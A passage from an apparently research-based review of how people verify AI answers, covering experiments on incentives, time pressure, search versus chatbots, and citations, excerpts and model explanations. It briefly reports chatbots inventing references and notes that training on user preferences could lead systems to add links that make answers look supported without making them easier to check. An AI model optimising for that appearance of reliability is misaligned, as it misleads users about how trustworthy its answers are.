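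The participants may nevertheless have weighed the odds sensibly. Those with AI advice and money at stake gave an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. If an answer really had a 73.5% chance of being right, giving it would earn 4.7 cents on average. Their mistake was to believe the AI. A larger reward doesn't correct a false belief about *p* unless it leads people to look for evidence. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants checked elsewhere, so the gains may have come from searching, thinking harder or ignoring the advice.

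Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested a reward combined with feedback. Participants solved logic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and could ask a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Of the 450 people in the third experiment, about half earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% of the time, compared with 87.6%), so they had not just become more suspicious of the chatbot's advice in general.

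The design can't show how much of this came from the money, because the same group got both rewards and feedback. People learn from feedback that the chatbot makes mistakes, which raises *p* in the checking rule, while a reward raises *L*. That group also got better at solving puzzles alone, with 64.2% of them right on a puzzle without the chatbot, compared with 42.4% of the others. Better reasoning would help them spot a wrong answer even if they trusted the chatbot as much as before.

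| Experiment | Change in reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, hard mazes | From $0.01 to $0.50 | People accepted fewer wrong suggestions |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, advice on request | From nothing to $0.10 gained or lost | Requests fell from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six, and right answers rose from 10% to 17% |
| The same, with a reminder at every question | The same | Requests fell from 5.27 to 4.53, and right answers rose from 11% to 16% |
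| The same, with advice always on screen | The same | Right answers rose from 7% to 14% |
| Shaw and Nave, logic puzzles | From nothing to $0.20, a lottery entry and feedback | Rejection of wrong advice rose from 20.0% to 42.3% |

All these experiments have consistent results, but relying less on AI is not always an improvement. When the advice is usually good, a bonus that makes people reject more of it can produce underreliance.

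### Time pressure and signs of trouble

A deadline makes every second more valuable, so the checking rule predicts fewer checks. Shaw and Nave tested a 30-second limit on 485 people. Those with the limit consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of the puzzles, and those without it on 53.9%. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the limit made little difference to how often they followed wrong advice (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without).

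Time pressure had no obvious effect on checking, but people with the limit followed right advice much less often (67.4%, against 80.3% without it). People with unlimited time were somewhat more likely to follow right advice than wrong advice, while those under pressure were, if anything, slightly more likely to follow wrong advice. The rule predicts a change in this direction, but the change could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The limit also left less time to read the chatbot's reply or finish the puzzle, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having less time to check.

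*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. People who noticed signs of unreliability also examined the responses more thoroughly. Spotting a contradiction takes very little effort because it requires only careful reading, but it helps only if the wrong answer contains one.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which 77 people did a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a language model that fed them plausible misinformation. Those who relied most on the model often copied whole paragraphs without first understanding the task. They sometimes hesitated over a false claim and then accepted it anyway. Counting uncorrected errors wouldn't distinguish this hesitation from complete unawareness, but the remedies differ, because a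 person who already has doubts needs a quick way to settle them.

### Search engines against chatbots

The effort of checking also depends on the tool. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people to choose a vehicle for an urban delivery service. For each of five pairs of cars, participants had to find the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Half the participants used a search engine built on Bing that returned links. The other half used a tool based on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences and could do the arithmetic, but provided no links and had no memory of earlier questions.

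People using the language model finished faster, wrote fewer but more complex queries, and were more satisfied than people using the search engine. When the model's information was reliable, the two groups chose about equally accurately. The fifth pair was set up to draw an error from the model. For one of its cars, a 2020 Toyota 4Runner, the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. This made the roomier car look smaller, and people using the model relied too much on the wrong figure.

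The search engine made some checking almost automatic. Someone looking for the cargo space would see several pages at once and might notice two different figures. Someone using the language model got one figure and had to decide to look for another. Participants received a flat $4, so a wrong choice did not reduce their pay, and skipping that step was a reasonable way to save time.

Everyone saw the 4Runner last, so the experiment can't show whether the four earlier questions had made people more trusting. It also tested a model from 2023 that couldn't search the web. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work, again reports faster searches with fewer, more complex queries. A second experiment used colour to mark doubtful figures, so it belongs with the evidence on warnings.

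Later comparisons support the finding that chat saves effort. Kaiser and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose the best of several options using either Google or ChatGPT, and let both groups visit other websites. According to Yazan and colleagues, the ChatGPT users visited fewer sites but did no worse. Liang and colleagues (2025) compared Bing Chat and Bing Search on 24 tasks. People did equally well with both, but they used less effort and felt more successful with chat.

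Two groups can perform equally well on average even if one does worse on the answers where checking matters. In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, people judged claims with help from either ChatGPT or Wikipedia passages. The ChatGPT group was faster and about as accurate overall, but did worse when ChatGPT was wrong. If a system is right 90% of the time, gaining 2 percentage points of accuracy on the questions it gets right makes up for losing 18 points on the ones it gets wrong. Skipping the extra websites in Kaiser and colleagues' experiment may therefore have been sensible on average but still have left some people with avoidable mistakes.

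### When errors become rare

Most of these AI systems were wrong far more often than the ones people use every day. Experiments on other kinds of inspection suggest that people may miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as an airport screener looks for weapons in bags. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

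Some of these misses may be motor errors, such as pressing the wrong key. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that people seldom missed rare targets in simple displays if they could correct their last response. Wolfe's group replied in 2009 that people still missed many rare targets in more complex displays, even when they could correct their responses.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) studied a related problem, automation complacency, in which people watch a reliable machine less closely than they should. Their participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the gauges for faults. People caught only about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes.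 People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the faults, so the problem was divided attention rather than poor eyesight or understanding.

When errors in AI answers are rare, people could catch a smaller share of them for two reasons. They might check fewer answers, which can be sensible, or they might check just as often but miss more of the errors in the answers they check. The share of errors they catch is roughly the share of answers they check multiplied by *d*, the chance that checking a wrong answer reveals the error.

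In the museum example, suppose that *d* follows Wolfe's figures, falling from 93% to 70% as errors go from half of all answers to one in a hundred. The figures are only illustrative, because reading a web page is different from searching a picture. With errors at one in a hundred and £20 at stake, a check costs £0.60 but averts an expected loss of only £0.14. Even if *d* stayed at 93%, the check would avert only £0.19. The traveller should skip the check either way, so the loss of attention doesn't change the decision.

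If an error would cost £200, the check is worth £1.40 with the lower *d* and £1.86 with the higher one, so the traveller should make it in both cases. But the careful traveller would miss 7% of the errors and the inattentive one 30%. The low-prevalence effect therefore matters most to people who have good reason to keep checking, such as an editor who must approve every AI-written paragraph.

The line between the two isn't always clear, because a check also involves deciding when to stop. If nearly every page confirms the answer, the expected benefit of reading another paragraph falls, and a good forager would move on sooner. Some overlooked errors may therefore result from a reasonable policy. Complacency is a problem when people would have wanted to look longer if they had known how many errors they were missing. Holding people accountable can help. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000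 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who were accountable for their accuracy were less likely to follow a wrong automated recommendation.

The experiments with language models provide little evidence about rare errors. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people opened outside sources about as often on the last question as on the first, although they sent the chatbot fewer messages over the session. But participants answered only six questions and did not learn during the task whether the chatbot had been right, so they had little reason to change their minds about it. The chatbot's 50% error rate was also more than ten times the 4.4% that Suzgun and colleagues measured for Gemini 3 Flash on news questions. Even the maze experiments used a system that was wrong a fifth of the time.

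A better test would give different groups systems that are wrong on half, a tenth or a fiftieth of their answers, and follow each group for hundreds of questions. A source with the correct fact would be one click away, and the researchers would record whether people opened it and whether they then corrected the answer. If people opened fewer sources as errors became rarer but still noticed the mistakes on the pages they opened, they might be saving time sensibly. If they kept opening the pages but missed more of the mistakes, encouraging them to open more sources would do little good.

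## What users say about checking, and what they do when watched

Browsing records leave out people's reasons and many of their checks. To fill these gaps, researchers have asked users about their habits and watched them work on their own tasks. But users may misremember what they did or make it sound better than it was.

### What a thousand users report

The survey in *When Should I Trust This?*, run by the polling company YouGov in May 2025, covered 1,000 US adults who used an AI system at least once a month. Almost all of them (94.7%) said they checked answers some of the time, while 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did.

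People rated how often they took each of seven checking steps, from "never" to "always". The questionnaire had no single question about how often they checked overall. The researchers probably combined the ratings. If so, someone who occasionally asked a friend and did nothing else would be in the 94.7%, and a person may have had to take all seven steps every time, including talking to an expert, to count as "always".

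Other questions produce very different numbers. Pyae asked frequent chatbot users which kinds of output they "always verify", and 68.0% selected facts. Respondents could select facts only by claiming that they always verify them. *Alignment Debt* (2025) counted people as verifiers if they reported comparing AI answers with any outside source. A claim that most users check AI answers is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the question.

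When YouGov asked people why they checked, 58.5% said to make sure their own information was accurate, 52.2% to be sure of it before sharing it, and 38.9% because the subject was important. People could choose several reasons, and someone who checks before sharing is also thinking about the consequences of an error. The answers show which reasons people recognise, but not whether the same person checks more when more is at stake.

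In the same survey, 79% of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health, 77% said so for legal matters and 72% for financial planning, but only 59% for everyday questions and 42% for games and entertainment. People evidently want warnings most where mistakes are most serious. This doesn't show that they check those answers most, because the question was about an imagined warning.

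### Measuring effort with a questionnaire

On average, users rated the statement that fact-checking AI takes too much time 2.92 out of 5, slightly towards disagreement. If effort stops people from checking, they might be expected to agree with the statement. But the rating is only weak evidence against the cost-benefit account, because people who check only when it is quick can truthfully say that checking doesn't take too long.

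The same researchers interviewed eight people, aged 16 to 29, who gave more specific answers. One said they would normally click on a source, but probably not in a rush, when reading it would be extra work. The checking rule predicts this. Some interviewees thought one credible source was enough for an answer, while others wanted three different ones or at least ten. These numbers resemble aspiration levels, but they are how many sources people want an AI system to supply, not how many pages they would open.

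*Information Foraging With Generative AI* (Klein-Avraham, Jonas and colleagues, 2026) applied foraging theory to surveys of 562 Germans and 500 Israelis from August and September 2024. The researchers measured the benefits of AI by asking whether its information was easy to understand and met users' needs. They measured the cost with three true-or-false questions about AI's limitations, so people who knew more about its errors counted as facing a higher cost.

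That doesn't fit the theory well. Someone who knows that chatbots make things up expects more errors, which raises *p* in the checking rule and gives them more reason to check. A higher cost of checking should give them less reason. The measure makes more sense for the decision to use AI at all, because an answer that may be wrong is worth less. Klein-Avraham and colleagues left out time and effort partly because AI takes less of both than search engines do. That is true of getting an answer, but not necessarily of checking one. They acknowledge that leaving these out weakens the measure.

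In an analysis of regular users in Germany, the group with the highest opinion of AI knew the least about its limitations, and everyone in it used AI for scientific information. But this group had only 24 people, and the analysis doesn't cover whether they checked what they read.

### Researchers at work

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use AI systems for work they had already planned. Each participant thought aloud over Zoom for 30 minutes and then had an interview. The team didn't mention its interest in checking until afterwards, so participants had less reason to check more than usual.

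Participants often checked an answer because something in it seemed off. One thought a summary didn't sound like the paper's authors, and another noticed that the chatbot had merged two items from a list. Participants were also suspicious of bold claims without a reference. Such cues take almost no effort to notice, but many are apparent only to people who already know the subject or the source. One participant admitted accepting answers on an unfamiliar subject if they sounded plausible, although others insisted on checking regardless of how much they knew. Relying on these cues leads people to check answers on the subjects they know best, which aren't necessarily the answers most likely to be wrong.

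Participants also considered how much an error mattered. Six noticed inaccuracies and left them uncorrected. One of them saw that the chatbot had written GPT-4 instead of GPT-4V and decided it made no difference. The same participant did check where a dataset came from, because understanding the dataset was the point of the task. It is hard to explain this difference, within the same half hour, as a fixed habit.

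Another participant, who had received inaccurate quotations before, looked up a new one in the original paper. The chatbot had joined parts of two separate sentences, but the participant accepted the quotation as correct and didn't check the next two. The check had found a flaw, so it didn't justify the extra trust that a successful check would have.

Once participants decided to check, they ran into further problems.

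| What they did | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Asked the AI system for sources | One asked three times and got invented references and the same two links |
| Opened a link in the answer | The page was missing, or was a different one |
| Looked for the AI's wording in the source | The search found nothing because the AI had rephrased the text |
| Judged the journal or author | The answer didn't name the publisher, so they had to look elsewhere |
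| Reread their own prompt | They blamed themselves for a mistake the AI had made |

Some answers cited no more than five sources in the text but listed many more at the end, 33 in one case. Three participants noticed such a mismatch, and two of them went through the full list. Other sources were real but didn't support the answer. An answer often began by repeating the user's question, and the titles below it contained the right words, so participants discovered that a paper was irrelevant only after opening it. In foraging terms, the scent was strong but misleading. One participant wrongly rejected a paper because a research tool had mislabelled it as a systematic review, although the chatbot had called it a study.

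Thinking aloud can reveal what prompts people to check an answer and where the check fails, but not what share of answers they check, because most quick decisions not to check went unspoken. The participants were all academics, and most used GPT-4o, an older model, so the study can't show how often ordinary users of current systems have the same problems.

### Checks put off until later

Six of the 16 researchers postponed checking until they needed the information for a paper or other work. This can save time, since people never use much of what they read. Suppose a check takes two minutes now but would take five if done later, because the researcher would have to find the claim again. If there is a one-in-five chance of using the claim, waiting reduces the average checking time from two minutes to one. Waiting saves time on average whenever the chance is below 40%.

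The calculation assumes that an unchecked error does no harm in the meantime and that the researcher eventually checks. Visani Scozzi and colleagues doubt both assumptions. People often keep relying on something they first took to be true, and they may never check it. The sessions were too short to show whether the six researchers went back to check.

In a longer study of informal learning, *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked people to spend eight days learning about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google, and to keep a daily diary of how they found information. The Google group added "-ai" to every query to remove AI Overviews.

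| Described in the diary | ChatGPT (98 entries) | Google (140 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Checking against another source | 3 | 27 |
| Checking against what they already knew | 4 | 4 |
| Intending to check, with no check described | 3 | 0 |

The three unfulfilled intentions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the examples Mittal and colleagues quote express doubt rather than a plan to check, such as a worry that ChatGPT's data came from 2023. The difference between the groups is more interesting, although someone who compares several websites may be looking for an answer and checking it at the same time.

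Mittal and colleagues warn readers not to treat these counts as measurements. Only 14 of the 40 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 of the 40 in the Google group completed the study. People have less time to forget before writing a diary entry than before answering a survey, but they write down only what seems worth mentioning and may leave out a quick look at a food label.

### When every step takes longer

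*Finding the Signal in the Noise* is based on interviews with 14 blind people about solving computer problems with forums and AI tools. All of them used screen readers, which read pages aloud. If a chatbot says to press a button that doesn't exist, a sighted user can often see the mistake at once, but a blind user may have to listen to the whole menu. Participants said that listening to a forum thread of 20 posts could take 25 to 30 minutes.

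If a two-minute check takes six minutes with a screen reader, the museum answer is worth checking only when an error would cost more than £45, rather than £15. But errors can do more harm to blind users. One participant refused to follow advice to reset a program because the reset might erase the settings that made the computer usable.

Earlier studies that the paper cites provide a rough test of the production model of search. Blind users spent about three times as long on search results as sighted users (106 seconds vs. 36) and visited fewer links per query (about 4 vs. 13). If each result takes three times as long to examine, the model predicts that users will examine a third as many per query, or about 4. The match is partly luck, because the figures come from different studies and blind users also write longer queries, which should make them examine more results.

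Participants left forums when threads became overwhelming, and AI tools when invented steps made checking too much work. The paper interprets this as leaving a patch when its yield falls. The marginal value theorem also predicts longer visits when travel between patches is slower. In the square-root example, if travelling and reading both take three times as long, the best stay is three times as long and yields the same amount of information. A blind user who spends half an hour in one thread may therefore be searching efficiently. The interviews can't test this prediction because the researchers didn't time visits or interview sighted users for comparison.

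### Why people report more checking than the records show

*Survey suggests readers still click on links after reading Google AI Overview* (Tobitt, 2025) describes a survey of 1,000 US adults for a marketing agency. More than eight in ten said they at least sometimes clicked on a website after seeing an overview. In Pew's browsing records, by contrast, people clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits to pages with an overview, and clicked on any result in about 9% of them.

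Much of this gap arises because the survey counts people and the records count visits. According to Search Engine Roundtable, 58% of Pew's participants saw at least one overview during the month. Given the number of searches in Pew's records, each of them saw an overview in about 24 searches on average. If each had a 9% chance of clicking each time, 90% of them would click at least once in the month and could truthfully say that they sometimes click. If the chance of opening a cited source were 1% each time, about 21% would open one at least once.

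Different denominators can't explain the whole gap between the survey and Pew's click data. In the same survey, 13.3% said they clicked every time. If they did, and saw as many overviews as everyone else, their clicks alone would push the overall rate above 13%. The two studies covered different people, and Pew probably missed some clicks, but many of those who answered "every time" were probably exaggerating.

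In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 63 people opened no outside source for any of the six questions, yet hardly anyone in the YouGov survey said they never check. Both findings can be true, because someone who doesn't check six answers about forests and plants may still look up a drug dose the next day.

Many checks also involve no clicks. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) lists ways students check AI solutions, such as solving the problem by hand, following the AI's steps or comparing answers with classmates. People may even check sources without opening them. In the user study for *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), the hover rate for ChatGPT's references was about 22%, while the click rate was about 12%. Hovering can bring up a short preview, which may be enough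 to show that a source is irrelevant.

Memory also limits what users can report. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 10% of adults weren't sure whether they ever read the summaries above search results. People who don't remember reading an AI answer are unlikely to be able to report whether they checked it.

For *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 52 people described how they used AI and then handed over their chat histories. In their descriptions, helping them think through a personal question ranked second among AI's roles, and making the decision for them ranked third. In the histories, making the decision ranked first and helping them think ranked second to last. The study shows that people's accounts of their own AI use can be badly wrong, though it didn't measure checking.

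People may have forgotten those requests, or they may have preferred to say they think for themselves. They may also overstate how often they check answers, because checking sounds responsible. If they exaggerated equally on every subject, surveys could still show where they check most. But they may exaggerate more about health than about recipes, because it is more embarrassing to admit to not checking a medical answer.

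## Citations, excerpts and other ways to make checking cheaper

If people skip checks because checking takes effort, designers can try to reduce the effort. Most start by adding links to the answer, but a link does only part of the work. When Google's AI Overview named the wrong river west of Goldsboro, it linked to a tourism website with the right one. A reader who wanted to catch the mistake still had to:

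1. notice the link
2. open it
3. find the passage about the river
4. compare it with the answer
5. judge whether a tourism website is a good source on rivers

Each step takes time, which raises *t* in the checking rule, and can also fail, which lowers *d*, the chance of catching an error. For example, Visani Scozzi and colleagues watched some researchers open the right source but fail to find the passage because the AI system had reworded it.

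| Design | Steps it shortens | What the reader still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| List of links below the answer | Opening a source | Work out which link belongs to which claim, find the passage, compare, judge the source |
| Link after each claim | Noticing the right link, opening it | Find the passage, compare, judge the source |
| Link to a highlighted passage | Opening the source, finding the passage | Compare, judge the source |
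| Quoted excerpt next to the claim | Opening the source, finding the passage | Compare, judge the source, consider what the excerpt leaves out |
| Claims and evidence side by side | Opening, finding and part of comparing | Confirm that the two match, judge the source |
| Explanation written by a model | Apparently all of them | Everything, if the explanation may be wrong too |

### A cheaper check or a substitute for one

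*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of 489,283 chatbot answers and users' replies to them, distinguishes a sign that evidence exists from a link that lets the user inspect it. The study treats a mention of an official report as only a sign. A link is also a sign, so it can affect checking in two opposite ways. It makes the source quicker to reach, but it also makes the answer look well supported, and a reader may accept that appearance (the "scent" in foraging terms) instead of opening the source.

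The museum example shows how the two effects compete. At a 5% chance of error, the two-minute check is barely worth making, because it averts an average loss of £0.80 and costs £0.60. Suppose a link doesn't shorten the check but makes the answer look more reliable, so the traveller puts the chance of an error at 3%. The check now seems to avert an average loss of only £0.48, so the traveller skips it, even though the answer is as likely to be wrong as before.

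If the link opened at the right sentence, the check might take 20 seconds and cost £0.10. The traveller would then check unless they thought the chance of an error was below about 0.6%. So a small improvement in the link can reduce checking, while a large one can increase it even if people trust the answer more.

In the health audit by Agnoli and colleagues, overviews without citations scored about as well as those with citations. The audit therefore gives little reason to think that cited answers are more often right, or to trust an answer more because it has citations.

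To tell the two effects apart, a study needs a comparison group without links, and it has to measure several things.

| Measure | If links make checking cheaper | If links replace checking |
|---|---|---|
| How often people open a source | Often | Rarely |
| Time spent on the answer | Longer when people open a source | About the same as without links |
| Accuracy when the AI is right | Higher | Higher |
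| Accuracy when the AI is wrong | Higher | Lower |

People who trust a system more will accept more of its right answers, so accuracy on right answers should rise whether or not people check them. An overall accuracy score can therefore hide whether people are checking, especially when the system is usually right. Trust ratings have the same problem, since people may trust a system more because they checked its answers or because they saw no need to.

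### Links and trust

Li and Aral (2025) ran the largest experiment on links and trust, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*. In March and April 2024, they showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. One group saw the answers with clickable links and another saw the same text without them. People rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

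Links had small effects, raising trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. For some questions in the group that saw links, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. This lowered trust by only 0.02 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that people don't notice a bad link, but it doesn't show that links make people believe false answers, because the text of the answer was the same with good and bad links, and the other links still worked. Two of the nine answers contained mistakes, and Li and Aral left both out of the comparison of good and bad links. One of them recommended policies against deflation to someone asking about inflation. Adding links clearly raised trust in that answer, even though it cited an article on how governments fight deflation. Links had no clear effect on trust in the other, which was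 about vaccines. Links can therefore make a wrong answer more convincing, but two questions are too few to show how often this happens.

The time and click data suggest that some people looked at the sources. People with links spent about six seconds longer on each question and made 0.33 more clicks. The click count covers the whole page, including the rating buttons, so it doesn't measure how often people opened sources. If every extra click opened a source, people spent an average of 18 extra seconds on each, enough for a glance but hardly enough to find a passage and compare it. Most of the extra time came in the first three questions. Even when the first answer had a bad link, people trusted it about as much as others did.

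Smaller studies also find that citations reassure people. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that citations significantly raised trust in a chatbot's answers. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Participants found answers with citations more trustworthy but didn't feel they had to check them. When they did check, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used, so they would repeat any mistake in those sources.

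*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* found that people seldom used the references on any chatbot tested. Their satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5, even with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

Companies may therefore gain from adding links that nobody opens. In *Search Arena* (2025), people comparing answers from AI search systems tended to prefer those with more citations. They were slightly less keen on answers that cited Wikipedia, although its pages are often easy to check. These are correlations, and answers with more citations may have been better in other ways. But a company that trained its system on such preferences could end up adding links without making any claim easier to check.

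### Explanations, sources and inconsistencies

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured how often people opened links, how long they took and how accurately they answered, all in one experiment. They gave 308 people eight hard questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from a fictitious AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. The reply could include a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

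| Theta's reply | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong | Minutes per question when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 0.89 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 1.05 |
| With links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 1.39 |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 1.44 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Links helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, as easier checking should. But links also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. Without an explanation, links raised average confidence on those questions from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, though about two-thirds of people with links still gave the wrong answer.

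With links alone, people caught more of Theta's errors than with links and an explanation, but they did worse when Theta was right. On these figures, if a system is right more than 57% of the time, people would get more correct answers overall with both. Most current systems are right far more often than that, so a company that looks only at average accuracy has good reason to keep the explanations.

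Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. People took about a minute longer on questions where they opened a source. Everyone received a flat $3.75, so the extra minute earned them no more money, and the checking rule would predict few visits.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and didn't open any. The first figure is surprisingly low, worse than tossing a coin, even though the links led to real, relevant and generally accurate pages. Opening a page evidently wasn't enough, since people still had to find the relevant fact and see that it contradicted Theta.

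Contradictions within an explanation were easier to use as signs of a wrong answer. One of Theta's replies included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, people were right 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. But only three questions had contradictory explanations, and Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random, so those questions may have been easier for other reasons.

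### Can unopened links help?

The same experiment offers some evidence that links help people who don't open them. When Theta was wrong, people were right 24.2% of the time if they saw links but didn't open them, and 19.5% of the time if they saw no links.

These two groups aren't strictly comparable, because people chose whether to open a link, and those who didn't may have been better at the questions to begin with. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap. People opened a link in a quarter of the cases, so if links made no difference in the other three-quarters, accuracy in the cases where people did open one would have been only about 5% without it. Chance is harder to rule out, since the gap is under 5 percentage points. If unopened links made people think harder, the effect was brief, because those people spent only a few seconds more than people without links.

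There are better arguments for links that don't depend on this gap. A reader who opens one link in fifty may open the one that matters. For example, someone planning a day out can ignore the source for the museum's history and open the one for the time of the last ferry. A low opening rate doesn't mean that links have failed, as long as readers check the right claims.

Links also let other people check on the reader's behalf. Xu and colleagues could compare 98,020 claims with their sources only because Google had attached the sources. A company that expects such audits has a reason to correct its system, and those corrections benefit every user.

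Searching for sources can improve an answer even if the reader never looks at them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to judge whether claims were true. It was right 59.5% of the time from memory and 78.0% of the time when they first gave it relevant passages from Wikipedia. This benefit comes from retrieving the sources, so the presence of links alone is no reason to trust an answer.

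### Passages and model explanations

With a link, the reader still has to find the passage. A system can instead show the passage, or have a model read it and explain what it means. The explanation is quicker, but it can be wrong.

Si and colleagues compared Wikipedia passages with AI explanations as aids to checking. They split 80 people into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims about Wikipedia topics. The claims were hard to judge because they came from a game in which players write statements to fool one another. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia passages for each claim, and the third saw an explanation by GPT-3.5, a 2023 model. The fourth saw the model's arguments for and against each claim, and the fifth saw both the passages and the ordinary explanation. The table splits the claims by whether the ordinary explanation reached the right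 verdict.

| Evidence shown | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People given an explanation took one minute per claim, compared with 2.5 minutes for people given passages, and were about as accurate overall (74% against 73%). The explanation is clearly the better choice for an unimportant question. But when the model was wrong, people given an explanation did worse than people given no evidence at all, and they spent no longer on those claims than on the others.

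Having the model argue both sides removed the overreliance, but it also reduced accuracy when the ordinary explanation was right. The model could make up a good case for a false claim. For example, it argued that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers, although he was fifth in the passages.

Adding passages to the explanation didn't help much either. People given both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the passages, yet they caught fewer of the model's mistakes than people given only the passages. The groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the explanation influenced how people read the evidence, and putting a source beside a persuasive summary won't fully undo the summary's effect.

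For about a fifth of the claims, the ten passages didn't contain all the evidence needed, and the model's verdicts on those claims were less accurate. So some of its errors were on claims that a reader with the same passages couldn't have settled either.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment with 162 people, found much the same problem with explanations. Participants checked 15 AI answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong; one, for example, placed a Scottish study in Canada. A third of the participants could open the whole article, a third saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation by a language model.

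| Evidence | Seconds per answer | Confidence (out of 5) | Overall accuracy | On right answers (estimate) | On wrong answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 4.1 | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 4.2 | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 4.2 | 80.8% | 98% | 41% |

The estimates in the last two columns follow from the overall accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted, given that 30% were wrong. The times cover only answers that people judged correctly.

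The three groups were about equally confident, and the differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. People with the model's explanations were the fastest, but they accepted 86.5% of the answers when only 70% were right, and they missed more than half of the errors. Comparing only speed, confidence and overall accuracy would have hidden this problem. People who used the paragraphs also saved time and didn't have this problem, though they rejected more right answers.

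The explanations had an unfair advantage in persuading people. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct, but the same model wrote both the answers and the explanations. Its instructions were to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong. An independent model with neutral instructions might have misled people less.

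The results for paragraphs depend on how common errors are. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong, and people had kept the same accuracy on right answers and the same accuracy on wrong ones, people with paragraphs would have judged 84% of the answers correctly. Someone who accepted everything without reading would have scored 95%. Even ignoring the time it takes, reading the paragraphs would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did nearly four times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

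The length of the answer also mattered. For simple facts such as a location, all three kinds of evidence worked about equally well. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were more accurate than people with the model's explanation. They also scored higher than people with three paragraphs, but that difference was less certain. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary draws on.

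Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had barely opened the evidence, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. Their results therefore show how well people judge evidence they have opened, but not whether making evidence easier to check leads more people to open it.

### Evidence for single claims

Some designs attach evidence to each claim. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for statements about visitors to an online shop. If a chatbot reports that 31.3% of users abandoned their shopping carts, the reader can point at the number and see which users it covers and how the system calculated it. Many chatbots offer only the code behind such a figure.

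In the first of two experiments, 90 people rated ten correct statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The average was 0.93 with no evidence, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with the new panels. Code raised the ratings almost as much as the panels did, even though people said they understood the system's steps much better with the panels. Of the 30 people who saw code, 17 were beginners at programming or had never programmed. They may have found the right number in the output printed beside the code, but if they didn't, they were reassured by code they could barely read.

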